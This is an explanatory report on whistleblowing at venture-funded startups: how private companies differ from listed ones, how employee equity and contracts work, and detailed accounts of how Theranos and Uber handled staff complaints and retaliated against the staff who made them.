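# Whistleblowers at fast-growing startups and how their employers retaliated

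## Private startups, whistleblowers and retaliation

A whistleblower is a current or former insider who reports wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the organisation. For example, Erika Cheung worked in the laboratory of the blood-testing company Theranos and later wrote to the US agency that inspects laboratories. Retaliation is harm an employer does to a worker because the worker reported a problem, such as when a manager marks down an engineer's performance review because she complained about him.

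Most famous whistleblower cases come from large organisations. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) drew a random sample from public lists of notable whistleblowers, and the median organisation in it had about 38,000 employees. Startups funded by venture capital (money from funds that buy stakes in many young companies, hoping a few will grow enormously) are usually much smaller, and they differ from big listed firms in other ways that matter to an employee who finds something wrong.

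### Theranos, Uber and OpenAI

In 2003, at nineteen, Elizabeth Holmes founded the company that became Theranos. She told investors that its portable analyser could run a full range of blood tests on a few drops from a finger. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investments in the US, charged Theranos and Holmes with fraud in 2018. According to the SEC's *Theranos, CEO Holmes, and Former President Balwani Charged With Massive Fraud* (2018), the device could do only a small number of tests, and Theranos ran most patient samples on other manufacturers' machines. Theranos and Holmes settled the SEC's charges without admitting or denying them. A jury later convicted Holmes in a separate criminal case.

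Susan Fowler, an engineer who had recently left the ride-hailing company Uber, published a blog post about sexual harassment there while the company was still private. By her account, summarised in the Tech Worker Handbook's *Susan Fowler*, human resources declined to discipline the manager she had reported. Uber hired Eric Holder, a former US Attorney General, to investigate, and its chief executive, Travis Kalanick, resigned a few months after the post.

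In 2024, the news site Vox reported that staff leaving OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, risked losing equity they had already earned unless they promised not to criticise the company. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned equity and that the condition did not belong in its documents.

The main events, in order:

- Early 2014: Tyler Shultz, a recent graduate working at Theranos, comes to doubt its tests and weighs whom to tell.
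- September 2015: Cheung writes to the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the US agency that certifies and inspects clinical laboratories.
- October 2015: The Wall Street Journal publishes its first investigation of Theranos.
- February 2017: Fowler publishes her post about Uber.
- June 2017: Kalanick resigns after investors demand it.
- March 2018: The SEC charges Theranos, Holmes and the former president, Ramesh Balwani, with fraud. Criminal charges follow in June.
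- January 2022: A jury finds Holmes guilty of defrauding investors. In November a judge sentences her to more than eleven years in prison.
- May 2024: Vox reports on OpenAI's exit agreements.
- June 2024: Current and former employees of leading AI companies sign an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) later cites in its discussion of whistleblower protection.
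- January 2026: A California law takes effect that protects some employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic risks.

### How a private company differs from a listed one

*Unicorniphobia* (Platt, 2023) describes the two sets of rules that now apply to the largest US companies. Listed companies, whose shares trade on a stock exchange, publish regular reports on their business and finances. Short-sellers (traders who profit when a share price falls) and financial analysts scrutinize those reports, and the SEC or shareholders may well sue over them. Private companies mostly avoid all this, although the rules against fraud still apply to them.

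Private companies disclose much less to the public than public companies do. According to *Taking Stock of Startup Stock Options* (Dorney, 2023), a private company worth over $1 billion must file essentially two public documents: a short notice to the SEC when it sells shares to investors, and a certificate of incorporation that sets out its classes of stock. A reader couldn't learn from either whether the product works. Investors do not always know much more. Those in one of Uber's late funding rounds reportedly got no financial information beyond a list of risks, according to *Private Company Lies* (Pollman, 2020).

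An insider's report is more valuable at a private company than at a listed one, because outsiders have so little else to go on. *Private Company Fraud* (2020), by the legal scholar Verity Winship, argues that regulators lose information they need to detect fraud as fewer companies go public, so the law should protect more whistleblowers at private companies. But secrecy can also leave an insider knowing only part of what is happening. According to an account that Pollman cites, Holmes split up information so that only she saw the whole of the system's development. A laboratory worker might therefore know that certain results looked wrong without knowing what managers had told the board.

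An employee might hope to go over a chief executive's head by appealing to the board of directors. At Theranos the board was a weak check because Holmes's shares carried enough extra votes to give her majority control, which she gave up in the 2018 settlement. Founder control has become more common. *Venture Fraud* (Dyck, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that venture investors controlled 60% of startup boards after the second funding round in 2003 and 25% in 2013. In the paper's own data, startups with founder-controlled boards were 88% more likely to commit fraud than those where investors held or shared control.

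That 88% is a relative figure, and the base is small. Of US venture-backed firms founded since 2000 that raised at least $10 million, 1.85% had been involved in detected fraud. That count includes allegations and lawsuits that courts dismissed. Dyck and colleagues left out labour violations and personal misconduct, so their result applies to a company like Theranos but hardly at all to what Fowler described at Uber. The more important point for employees seems to be that a founder who controls the board can both commit fraud and decide what happens to the person who reports it.

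### Pay that depends on the company's value

Startups pay staff partly in shares, or in options, which are rights to buy shares later at a price fixed in advance. Employees earn this equity over time, a process called vesting. HyRing's *Stock Options*, a recruitment vendor's glossary, describes the standard schedule, in which nothing vests during the first year, a quarter vests at the end of it, and the rest vests monthly over the next three years. An engineer with 4,800 options who leaves after eighteen months therefore keeps 1,800.

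Startup employees who keep their shares may still be unable to sell them. Employees of listed companies can look up a market price and sell, but a private company's shares don't trade on an exchange. US rules allow resale after a year, but Pollman notes that many startups restrict it by contract. Some organise occasional sales for selected employees. The employer then has a say in who gets cash and when, which gives it some leverage over anyone thinking of speaking out.

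The headline valuation can also badly overstate what employees hold. Dorney gives a hypothetical company with 10 million common shares, the kind employees get, and 5 million preferred shares, which a venture fund has just bought at $10 each. The usual method multiplies the latest price by all 15 million shares and arrives at $150 million. But the fund's contract entitles it to its $50 million back first and then to a third of whatever remains. Applying those terms to different sale prices gives:

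| Company sells for | Fund receives | Fund, per share | Common holders receive | Common, per share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $150 million | $83.3 million | $16.67 | $66.7 million | $6.67 |
| $125 million | $75 million | $15.00 | $50 million | $5.00 |
| $50 million | $50 million | $10.00 | nothing | nothing |

So if bad news cuts this company's value by two thirds, the fund gets its money back and the staff get nothing. Many real contracts give common shareholders better terms than this one, but startup investors usually buy preferred shares with some priority over common shareholders.

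WeWork, which rented out shared offices, had a private valuation of $47 billion in 2019. When it published the documents for a planned stock-market listing, investors objected to its losses and governance, and the valuation fell by 70% almost immediately, according to Pollman. Thousands of employees held options that became worthless. An employee who reports a serious problem at a company like this may be destroying part of her own pay and that of her coworkers, who may resent her for it.

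### The contracts that staff sign

A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) is a contract that forbids revealing information the employer calls confidential. An NDA could stop a Theranos chemist from telling a competitor how the analyser worked.

A non-disparagement clause is a contract term that forbids criticising the employer, even with true or public facts. A former employee who signed one could breach it by writing that her old company spends too little on safety, even if every number came from the company's website.

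A trade secret is information that is actually secret, that has economic value because it is secret, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. An unpublished manufacturing process is a typical example. The Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined (18 U.S.C. § 1839(3))*, a model instruction for juries in federal criminal trials, requires all three elements. The law determines what counts as a trade secret, whereas the scope of an NDA can depend on what the employer chooses to call confidential. Facts that an employee has only memorised can qualify as trade secrets, but the skills she developed on the job cannot.

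Forced arbitration is a contract term that sends future disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. If an engineer signed such a term when she joined and later accused her manager of harassment, an arbitrator would hear her case rather than a judge and jury. The Economic Policy Institute, a labour-oriented US think tank, says research shows that these procedures overwhelmingly favour employers.

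### Reporting inside, to an authority, or in public

"Blowing the whistle" can mean any of three acts, which carry quite different risks. The current text of the EU's whistleblower directive (European Union, 2024) defines them separately. Internal reporting means telling someone within the organisation. External reporting means telling an authority whose job includes receiving such reports. Public disclosure means making the information available to everyone, for instance in a blog post. Talking to a journalist is closest to public disclosure, since the usual aim is publication.

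Fowler complained to human resources and went public after leaving. At Theranos, Shultz took his concerns to Holmes, Cheung wrote to CMS, and both spoke to the Wall Street Journal. *Out for Blood* (Harris, Agle and colleagues, 2020), a business-school case based largely on interviews with Shultz, lists the choices he had in early 2014: go to the investors, go to regulators, blow the whistle externally in some other way, or leave quietly. Shultz also had a connection that almost no junior employee has. His grandfather, the former Secretary of State George Shultz, sat on the Theranos board, but was also one of Holmes's biggest supporters.

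An internal report gives the employer a chance to fix the problem cheaply, but it also reveals who noticed it. An authority can often demand records and keep the whistleblower's name confidential, though this helps only if some authority has power over the problem. A worker can go public without anyone's permission, but doing so gives the employer its best argument that the worker broke a promise of confidentiality.

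The law can also treat these acts differently. The European Union's directive protects a worker who reports to an authority without trying the employer first, if she has reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true and that the directive covers it. To keep that protection after going public, she generally must also meet one of two conditions. Either she has already reported to an authority and no appropriate action followed in time, normally within three months, or she has reasonable grounds to believe that the public faces an imminent or manifest danger, or that reporting to the authority would bring retaliation or achieve little. American protection comes from a patchwork of statutes and depends much more on the subject of the report.

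Many whistleblowers try more than one route. Of the 30 whom Beri and Baker studied, half made their first report internally, and at least 83% made their last report to an outside party. The sample probably overstates how often whistleblowers end up reporting externally, because it contains only well-known cases in which the report had some success. People who told a manager and then either got the problem fixed or gave up would be unlikely to appear in it.

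### Telling retaliation from lawful conduct

Employers may protect real secrets and dismiss people who do their jobs badly, even when the person involved has reported a problem. A company that sues an engineer for taking design files to a competitor is defending its property. If it threatens a laboratory worker for telling a regulator that patients are getting wrong results, that looks much more like punishment for the report, even if its lawyers cite trade secrets in both cases. It matters who received the information. The European Union's directive, for example, bars authorities from using or disclosing trade secrets in a report beyond what proper follow-up requires.

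Sometimes the purpose of a lawsuit is unclear. In 2016 WeWork sued a former employee who had given reporters an internal document showing that the company was well short of its financial goals. WeWork said that the information did not reflect its "operating momentum". Companies have an ordinary interest in keeping their forecasts confidential, but WeWork also had an obvious reason to discourage further leaks, and the lawsuit could have served both purposes.

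Dismissal raises the same difficulty. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces US laws against workplace discrimination, which cover complaints like Fowler's; other statutes govern reports of fraud or unsafe products. In its *Questions and Answers* on retaliation, the EEOC asks for evidence that the worker did something the law protects, such as complaining of harassment, that the employer took a "materially adverse" action, and that retaliation caused that action.

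The second element is fairly easy to meet. It covers anything that might deter a reasonable person from complaining, even if the worker was not deterred. This can include a lowered evaluation, unusually close scrutiny or a lawsuit. Trivial slights do not count. In one case, courts held that temporarily moving someone from an office to a cubicle was not enough.

Causation is the hard part of a retaliation claim. The worker has to show that retaliation is more likely than not, and against a private employer she must show that the employer would not have acted without the retaliatory motive. Suppose a manager resents an engineer's complaint and is glad to dismiss her, but she also missed every deadline that year. Her claim fails if the company would have dismissed her without the complaint.

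Managers seldom write down that they are punishing a worker for complaining, so the worker usually has to rely on circumstantial evidence. According to the EEOC, this can include suspicious timing, milder treatment of colleagues who behaved the same way but hadn't complained, and proof that the employer's stated reason is false. The employer may respond that the decision-maker didn't know about the complaint, or that the reason was poor performance or a round of layoffs.

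This kind of evidence is probably thinner than usual at a hypergrowth startup, a young, usually venture-funded private company that puts very fast growth ahead of most other aims. Teams and managers change every few months, so the timing often has an innocent explanation. The company may have only two or three people in comparable jobs and no settled standard for judging any of them. Any records are on the company's systems, and an employee typically loses access to them the day she is dismissed.

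## What Theranos laboratory staff reported to management

The complaints at Theranos are easier to assess than most because they were largely about numbers. Erika Cheung and Tyler Shultz both joined in 2013, straight from university. Cheung ran tests in the laboratory, and Shultz worked on validation, which means showing that a new test is accurate enough to offer to patients. Adam Rosendorff, a doctor, directed the laboratory. All three told senior managers that they did not trust results from the company's own technology.

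By late 2013 Theranos was selling tests to the public in Walgreens pharmacies. Its own analyser, the Edison, never ran more than twelve kinds of test. Theranos also used other manufacturers' machines, some of which it modified to accept small samples.

### Quality control

Before a laboratory tests patients' blood on a machine, staff check the machine with a quality-control run. They measure a sample with a known value, such as a solution containing a set amount of vitamin D, and compare the reading with limits fixed in advance. If the reading is outside those limits, they should stop testing patients on that machine until they have found the cause.

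Many laboratories set the limits two standard deviations above and below the expected value. (The standard deviation measures how widely repeated readings scatter around their average.) An instrument that works properly gives readings outside those limits about 5% of the time by chance, so an occasional failure is only weak evidence of a fault.

In *Former Theranos lab worker details concerns*, O'Brien reported for CNN that prosecutors at Holmes's trial showed jurors a chart of internal data from March 2014 in which roughly 25% of quality-control tests on Theranos's own devices failed. Cheung testified that approved machines from other manufacturers rarely failed. According to MassDevice, she also testified that the failure rate was about 30% for prostate cancer tests and more than 50% for thyroid tests.

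Whether a properly working machine could fail 25% of the time depends partly on how the laboratory counted failures. If the limits were two standard deviations and a run failed when any control sample fell outside them, such a machine would fail about 10% of runs with two samples and about 14% with three, still well below 25%. With one sample per test, random scatter alone would produce a 25% failure rate only if the readings spread about 1.7 times as widely as they should.

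Questioned by Lance Wade, a lawyer for Holmes, Cheung agreed that these runs used control material, not patients' blood. A 25% failure rate therefore doesn't imply that 25% of patients got wrong results. Theranos also did not use devices on patients after they had failed, according to the Ninth Circuit's *Order and Amended Opinion* (2025), in which the federal appeals court upheld the convictions of Holmes and Ramesh Balwani, the company's president.

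But Cheung said that changing the device did not help, because about one test in four failed across the whole system. A machine with that failure rate has a 94% chance of passing at least one of two runs, even if nobody repairs it in between, so a pass is weaker evidence that it works. The judges accepted that she needed no scientific training to suspect the machines. They repeated the trial judge's comparison that if several toasters of one model keep burning bread on normal settings, an ordinary user can conclude that something is wrong with the model.

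Jurors also saw evidence from patient samples. KTVU's *Elizabeth Holmes Trial* describes a spreadsheet that compared Edison results with those from conventional machines. The Edison result sometimes showed three times as much vitamin D. When staff reran the same samples, the conventional machines typically gave an identical result, while the Edisons often gave a very different one.

In 2016 a new laboratory director, Kingshuk Das, reviewed the Edison's data from 2014 and 2015 and told Holmes that the machines had apparently never worked. She blamed poor control of the laboratory, not the device. Cheung said that other manufacturers' machines in the same laboratory failed less often, which suggests the device was at least partly at fault. But federal inspectors also found quality-control failures on some of the modified machines, so poor laboratory practice was probably part of the problem.

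### Deleting outliers

Laboratories often express scatter as a coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. Suppose a machine measures the same sample six times and gives 10, 11, 9, 10, 16 and 4. The mean is 10 and the standard deviation is about 3.8, so the coefficient of variation is about 38%. If someone deletes the 16 and the 4 as outliers, the machine is just as erratic as before and the mean is still 10, but the standard deviation falls to about 0.8 and the coefficient of variation to about 8%.

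Shultz told the Wall Street Journal that results varied widely when staff reran tests on the same blood, and that Theranos routinely discarded outlying values from its validation reports to reduce the variability, according to KQED. Cheung said employees also deleted data during quality control, frequently removing up to two of six data points so that a run would pass. Deleting readings from a validation report makes a test look more precise than it is. Deletions in quality control have a more immediate effect, because staff can then test patients on a machine they should have stopped using.

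Laboratories can legitimately delete a reading if, for example, an air bubble or a jammed part spoiled it, and Cheung agreed that they sometimes remove an outlandish value. But they need to write the rule for doing so before they see the results. According to Fox Business' *Elizabeth Holmes trial*, Cheung testified that Theranos had no definition of an outlier and nobody assigned to decide what counted as one. Bad readings are also hard to treat as rare accidents if staff have to discard a third of the data. Shultz remembered the tips of the device's pipettes falling off during runs and jamming the gears, which is the kind of machine fault that quality-control runs are meant to catch.

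Wade answered with calibration tables in which Theranos had recorded its deletions and validation documents that the laboratory director, not Holmes, had signed. The tables make it harder to argue that Theranos hid the deletions from everyone, but they don't show that the deletions were justified. The tables also covered calibration, in which staff adjust a machine against known standards, whereas Cheung was objecting to deletions that let a machine pass its routine checks.

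### Proficiency testing

In proficiency testing, an independent organisation sends samples to many laboratories without telling them the values, then grades their results. US rules require each laboratory to test these samples with the methods it routinely uses for patients.

Mark Pandori, another former Theranos laboratory director, testified that the company tested its proficiency samples on other manufacturers' machines while it tested patients' samples on its own. The proficiency results therefore showed only how well the other manufacturers' machines worked. Rosendorff also testified that managers were unwilling to do proficiency testing properly.

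The Edison was hard to grade because graders usually compare laboratories that use the same method, and no other laboratory had one. That might justify checking it in a different way, but results from another machine alone don't test the Edison. Theranos ran the same tests internally on both kinds of machine. Pandori said the differences were large enough to make him question the Edison's accuracy, although he added that only an expert would appreciate this because the differences "don't look large".

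### Cheung's objections

In November 2013, about a month after she started, Cheung reported that an Edison kept failing its vitamin D quality-control runs. The laboratory's rules barred her from testing a patient's sample on it. Management's first response was reasonable. Balwani wrote that the performance was "beyond unacceptable", and Holmes asked whether the laboratory could use a conventional machine instead and how quickly staff could fix the problem.

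Cheung testified that an employee then left out some of the data so that the device appeared to pass, and that the laboratory ran the patient's sample on it. She disagreed with the decision. The emails don't show that Holmes or Balwani knew how the device had passed that day.

Later she took her wider concerns to Balwani in person. By her account, he asked what made her think she was qualified to make these judgments, and she came away thinking she had to process patients' samples without question to keep her job. She resigned in April 2014, after about six months at Theranos.

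Holmes's lawyers made a similar point about Cheung's qualifications at trial. Federal rules let her perform only simple tasks, and her superiors included people with doctorates and a medical degree. According to Courthouse News, Wade showed her a 2014 document she had never seen that described how staff should correct errors on the devices. He also suggested that Theranos had tested only about 10 patient samples in November 2013 and 17 in December, but Cheung couldn't remember the numbers.

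Cheung may not have known about every attempt to fix the machines, and low numbers would mean that fewer patients were at risk in those first months. But neither point does much to rebut what she reported. Balwani himself described her work as scanning barcodes, loading samples and pressing start, and if the work was that simple, she didn't need a doctorate to report that the machine kept failing.

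### Shultz's email and Balwani's reply

Shultz decided to speak up after his team tried the company's syphilis test on themselves. In a 2025 talk, he said that more than 20% of them got a false positive and that Theranos validated the test anyway (Smith, 2025, *Inside a Whistleblower's Ordeal*).

One team is a small sample, so the true false-positive rate may have been quite different. But a rate near 20% would make a positive result almost useless. If 10 of 1,000 customers had syphilis and the test detected all 10, it would also give about 198 healthy customers a positive result, so about 95% of the positives would be wrong.

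He first went to Holmes, with whom he felt he was on friendly terms, and asked about the accuracy figures on the company's website. She seemed surprised and sent him to the vice president in charge of biostatistics, who told him that later tests had cleared up the ambiguous results.

Laboratories normally repeat ambiguous tests, but the explanation only works if the second result is much more reliable than the first. If the laboratory in the syphilis example reran every positive, and the errors in the two runs were independent, about 40 healthy people would test positive twice, along with the 10 who have the disease. Four in five of those positives would still be wrong. The retest would help even less if the same fault caused the errors in both runs. According to the spreadsheet that Cheung discussed at trial, a second run on an Edison often produced a new disagreement.

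On 11 April 2014, Shultz emailed his concerns to Holmes. He complained that Theranos had doctored research and ignored failed quality-control checks, according to KFF Health News' *The Man Who First Blew The Whistle On Theranos*, which summarises the Wall Street Journal's later story. He had already sent an anonymous complaint to New York State.

Holmes forwarded the email to Balwani, who replied by belittling Shultz's grasp of basic mathematics and laboratory science. As Shultz remembers it, Balwani called him arrogant and ignorant and wrote that if he had any other last name, he would already have been "held accountable in the strongest way". Shultz, who had been at Theranos for eight months, replied by giving two weeks' notice.

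Balwani's remark about Shultz's surname reads as a threat, even though Theranos did not dismiss him. Balwani implied that an employee without a grandfather on the board would have been punished for sending the same email. The insults about Shultz's mathematics did not show whether the company had good reasons for discarding the readings.

### The laboratory director

Rosendorff was much harder to dismiss as unqualified. He had trained in laboratory medicine and spent five years overseeing tests at a children's hospital, and his job at Theranos was to make sure its results were fit for patient care.

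In August 2013, before the Walgreens launch, the laboratory director emailed Holmes that the device was not ready, and he raised problems with training and staffing. He also spoke to her about the accuracy of three tests. MassDevice's *Former Theranos lab director takes the stand* reports his testimony that she was trembling a little and seemed nervous but not surprised. She told him that the laboratory could substitute approved conventional machines when needed, according to Dark Daily.

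Theranos sold a test for hCG, a hormone that doctors use to monitor pregnancies. After a result wrongly indicated that a patient was having a miscarriage, Rosendorff told his staff to run all further hCG tests on approved machines. But the laboratory continued to use Theranos devices, according to Oxygen's *Elizabeth Holmes was trembling about bad test results*. In June 2014 Holmes's brother Christian, who handled complaints about results, emailed her and Balwani that the test was causing serious problems for patients.

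Christian Holmes also asked Rosendorff for a "constructive" way to deal with a doctor who was puzzled by a patient's cholesterol numbers. Rosendorff thought the technology was at fault and refused to defend the results, the Mountain View Voice reported. At one point he asked Balwani to take his name off the laboratory's federal licence so he would no longer be legally responsible for its problems. He left in November 2014 and testified that he had felt pressured to vouch for tests he didn't trust, according to O’Brien's *Former lab director who helped reporter break Theranos story*.

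Holmes's lawyers told the jury that the laboratory director, not the chief executive, decides whether tests are accurate, and argued that Rosendorff's incompetence had hidden the problems from her. Under cross-examination, Rosendorff acknowledged that Theranos had made efforts at quality control, according to The Almanac's *Former lab director acknowledges attempts at quality control during time at Theranos* (2021). In May 2014 emails (Ramamurthy, Rosendorff and Young, 2014), he congratulated Daniel Young, a vice president, on "cracking" a problem, although Balwani restricted who in the laboratory could know the method.

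The company was trying to fix at least some of its problems, and Rosendorff knew it. The claim that he didn't inform Holmes is much weaker, because he had emailed her before the launch and then raised specific tests with her. He was legally responsible for the results but didn't have enough authority to change how the laboratory produced them. For example, he couldn't get the hCG test moved to another machine.

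### The appeal to George Shultz

Tyler Shultz and Cheung also told his grandfather George, the board member, over dinner that what he was hearing from the company did not match what happened inside it, BNN Bloomberg (2021) reported from the trial. Cheung said demonstrations for visitors were a facade. Staff would prick a visitor's finger and put the cartridge into an Edison, then three or four employees would take it downstairs and run the tests on modified machines from other manufacturers.

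A director could have checked the staff's concerns without understanding statistics, for instance by asking an independent specialist to follow one sample from the finger to the printed result. George Shultz dismissed them. According to his grandson, he believed that Theranos ran every test on its own devices, that it kept other manufacturers' machines only for validation, and that medical evacuation helicopters in Afghanistan carried its analysers. General James Mattis, another director, later testified that the military had never deployed the Edison.

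George Shultz died in 2021, and what he thought at the time is known mainly from Tyler. In *Tyler Shultz Truth and Consequences from the Theranos Whistleblower*, an interview with Kawasaki, Tyler recalled his grandfather saying that he was over ninety, had fought in a world war and had negotiated the end of the Cold War, so he knew that this was real. In late 2018 or 2019, George finally told Tyler that Tyler had been right, but he never apologised.

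The directors included a transplant surgeon, William Frist, and a former head of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, William Foege, so Tyler exaggerated when he said that none of them had any medical experience. More medical knowledge on the board might have helped, but directors also had to be willing to test what Holmes told them.

### Why the internal reports failed

Holmes and Balwani responded to some bad news and wanted failing machines fixed quickly. But the staff could not get them to suspend sales of the tests until the machines worked.

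Surekha Gangakhedkar, a manager in charge of validating tests for the Edison, told Holmes in September 2013 that the devices were still having problems, and resigned. Gangakhedkar said Holmes replied that she had promised to deliver to customers and didn't have much choice about the launch. Holmes's lawyer, Lance Wade, pointed out that Gangakhedkar worked in research and development, not the patient laboratory, but her warning was about whether the device was ready for patients.

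Fear kept other employees quiet. In *Lessons from the Theranos Whistleblower* (Kurczy, 2019), Tyler Shultz said he knew of only a few people who had taken concerns as high as Holmes or Balwani, and that the company fired them almost immediately. Not everyone who spoke up was fired, since Rosendorff and Gangakhedkar both warned Holmes and then left by choice. But colleagues with mortgages, children or work visas had good reason not to risk their jobs.

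The larger problem was that complaints went to the people they were about. Balwani oversaw the patient laboratory, and Holmes had him answer Tyler Shultz's email about its failures. Her brother dealt with the doctors who questioned results. Staff also tried George Shultz, the only person they approached who was senior to Balwani and outside management, but he relied for his facts on Holmes, who acknowledged that "ultimately all roads" at Theranos led to her. She and Balwani had promised working tests to Walgreens and to investors, so agreeing with the laboratory staff would have meant admitting that they could not keep those promises.

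## How Uber handled Susan Fowler's complaints

Susan Fowler chose Uber partly because it had a human resources (HR) department where employees could take complaints about managers. Her two previous technology employers were too small to have one, according to Lopatto (2020) in *TO EXPOSE SEXISM AT UBER, SUSAN FOWLER BLEW UP HER LIFE*.

Fowler worked at Uber from November 2015 to December 2016 as a site reliability engineer, helping to keep its software running. Uber never sued or dismissed her, but by her account, managers penalized her for complaining through ordinary decisions about teams, transfers and performance scores. Fowler is the only source for most of the details, which she published on 19 February 2017 in a blog post, *Reflecting on one very, very strange year at Uber*. The post identified people only by job title.

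### The first complaint

On Fowler's first day with the team she had chosen, her manager told her over company chat that he was looking for women to have sex with. She reported him to HR with screenshots of the messages. She says HR and senior managers agreed that this was sexual harassment but gave him only a warning, because it was his first offence and he was a "high performer".

Many employers warn an employee for a first act of misconduct and dismiss them for a repeat. That is defensible, but it only works if HR knows what the person has done before.

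HR then told Fowler she could either find another team or stay and accept that the manager would probably give her a poor review. She wanted to stay because the team was struggling with a project in her area of expertise. One HR representative told her that a bad review wouldn't count as retaliation, since she had been "given an option". Fowler left the team and spent several weeks finding another.

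Separating two employees after a complaint is also normal, but Uber could have moved the manager or had somebody else write Fowler's review instead of leaving the choice to her. The representative's legal point was weak too. Under the EEOC's test, a lowered evaluation can be retaliation if the complaint caused it, even if the employee was warned in advance. The warning would also be good evidence that HR expected the retaliation.

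Over the next few months Fowler met other women engineers who said they had reported the same manager, some before she joined. Someone reported him again, and HR still called it his first offence. Fowler and several of the others then each booked a meeting with HR. The representative told Fowler that nobody else had ever reported him and that the other women had nothing bad to say about him. He eventually left Uber, and Fowler never learned why.

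Poor record-keeping might explain why HR first told Fowler that the manager had a clean record, but that explanation is much less convincing once several women had complained about him at around the same time. HR can ordinarily decline to discuss one employee's complaint with another, but that doesn't justify giving a false answer.

### The blocked transfers and the altered review

Fowler did well on her new team, but her part of the company was chaotic, with managers openly scheming for each other's jobs, so she asked to transfer to another part. She had a perfect performance score, and managers elsewhere in the company wanted her. Her own managers blocked the transfer, citing undocumented performance problems. When she pressed them, they first said her work wasn't technical enough, then said performance problems could concern things outside work.

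Fowler waited for her next review, which was excellent, and applied again a couple of months later. This time managers told her that someone had changed her review and score, and that she no longer qualified. Their stated reason was that she showed no signs of an upward career trajectory, though she was publishing a book on software engineering and speaking at major conferences at the time.

Companies often stop weak performers from transferring, so that managers can't pass their problems to each other. Fowler says that Uber changed her performance score after calibration had finished, so calibration doesn't explain the change. In calibration, which companies often use to adjust scores, managers compare ratings across teams and fit them to a fixed curve. If the curve allows two top scores in a group of ten, a third excellent engineer gets a lower one and may not know why.

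Her manager told her the new score had no real-world consequences, but it affected her salary and bonus. She also lost a place on a graduate programme in computer science at Stanford, because Uber paid only for employees with high scores.

Whether this was retaliation is less clear. The man she first reported was not among the managers who blocked her transfers, and Fowler suggests another motive. She overheard her manager boasting that he still had women on his team while other teams were losing theirs. If he lowered her score to keep her, he may have treated her unfairly because she was a woman, but not necessarily to punish her for a complaint, and a court would have to separate the two motives.

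### The leather jackets and the threat of dismissal

Fowler says women made up over 25% of her part of the company when she joined and less than 6% by the time she was trying to leave it. She blamed the chaos and sexism. When she asked a director what Uber was doing about the decline, he replied, in her paraphrase, that the women needed to be better engineers.

Uber had promised everyone in the group a leather jacket, but then told the six remaining women that it would not order theirs because there were too few of them. The director said that Uber had a bulk discount on jackets for more than 120 men, and that paying more for the women's jackets would be unequal. The women could have jackets if they found some at the men's price. As a purchasing decision, this was petty but easy to defend, and Fowler lost only a jacket.

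Fowler forwarded the emails to HR, which called her to a meeting. The HR representative asked whether Fowler had noticed that she was the common theme in all her reports, then told her that HR had no record of them. The representative also asked which email addresses and chat rooms the women engineers used to talk to each other, and said it was unprofessional to report things to HR by email.

An HR department can reasonably ask whether one employee is the source of repeated conflicts, and it may need the names of witnesses. But asking how women at Uber communicated had little to do with an email about jackets. The last instruction is the most worrying, because if HR keeps no record of complaints and discourages written ones, an employee who later claims retaliation will struggle to prove that she complained at all. Fowler had kept her own copies. She later advised workers to document everything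 and to complain through the proper channels even if they are unlikely to work, according to MPR News' *Uber whistleblower takes on Silicon Valley, armed with Stoic philosophy*.

Less than a week after the meeting, her manager told her she was on very thin ice for reporting his manager to HR, and that Uber could fire her if she did it again. He pointed out that employment in California is at will, which means an employer can fire someone without giving a reason. But employers still cannot fire someone for a reason the law forbids, such as complaining about sex discrimination. Fowler reported the threat to HR and to the chief technology officer, Thuan Pham. She says both acknowledged the threat was illegal but neither did anything, and that she later heard the manager was another "high performer".

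None of the routine explanations fit this threat, because the manager stated both the penalty and the reason for it. Nobody would have to infer his motive from timing or from how he treated Fowler's colleagues. But the conversation was private, so Uber could have disputed what he said. Fowler had another job offer within a week. By her count, women made up 3% of the more than 150 engineers in the group on her last day.

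The strain also affected her health. Fowler told Lopatto that she slept badly and had panic attacks, and she has not worked as a software engineer since leaving Uber.

### What the two inquiries made public

On the day the post appeared, Uber's chief executive, Travis Kalanick, promised an "urgent" investigation, Fortune (2017) reported. He called the behaviour Fowler described "abhorrent and against everything Uber stands for and believes in", according to the Los Angeles Times. Uber hired two law firms. Perkins Coie examined individual complaints, while Eric Holder and Tammy Albarrán of Covington & Burling reviewed the workplace as a whole.

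In June 2017 a Perkins Coie lawyer told staff what the firm had done with 215 HR claims, which included harassment, discrimination and retaliation. Newcomer, in *Uber Fires More Than 20 Employees in Harassment Probe*, gave the results from a person familiar with the matter:

- Uber had dismissed more than 20 people.
- 31 employees were in counselling or training.
- 7 had received written warnings.
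- 57 claims were still open.
- 100 claims had led to no action.

These figures count both people and claims, but they add up to 215 if each person represents one claim and Uber dismissed exactly 20. If so, a little over a third of the 158 closed claims had led to some consequence. That is a lot of substantiated misconduct for HR to have left unresolved, although the "no action" cases could include claims that nobody could prove as well as false ones.

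Covington's inquiry was broader. Covington & Burling (2017) interviewed more than 200 current and former employees, including people who knew about Fowler's allegations, and searched databases containing over 3 million documents. The first recommendation was that the board consider giving some of Kalanick's responsibilities to other managers. The firm also proposed more independent directors, an independent chair, and a way for serious complaints to reach the board's audit committee without passing through management. Several of the other recommendations correspond closely to Fowler's story:

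| What Fowler described | What Covington recommended |
| --- | --- |
| HR called repeated complaints about one man a first offence | Software that shows earlier complaints, so that Uber can deal with repeat offenders |
| Managers protected "high performers" | Considering zero tolerance for proven harassment, whatever the person's performance |
| Managers blocked her transfers | An independent check on each request, and at least one transfer within a set period regardless of performance |
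| Someone lowered her score without a clear explanation | More transparent reviews and an end to calibration |
| A manager threatened to dismiss her for going to HR | Legal review before Uber dismisses anyone who has complained of harassment or retaliation |

The board unanimously adopted all the recommendations. Kalanick went on leave the day Uber published the recommendations and resigned a week later. Fowler's post began this process, but Uber was also dealing with other scandals by then. For example, it had used a fake version of its app to evade local authorities, and it dismissed an executive who had obtained the medical records of a passenger raped by her driver.

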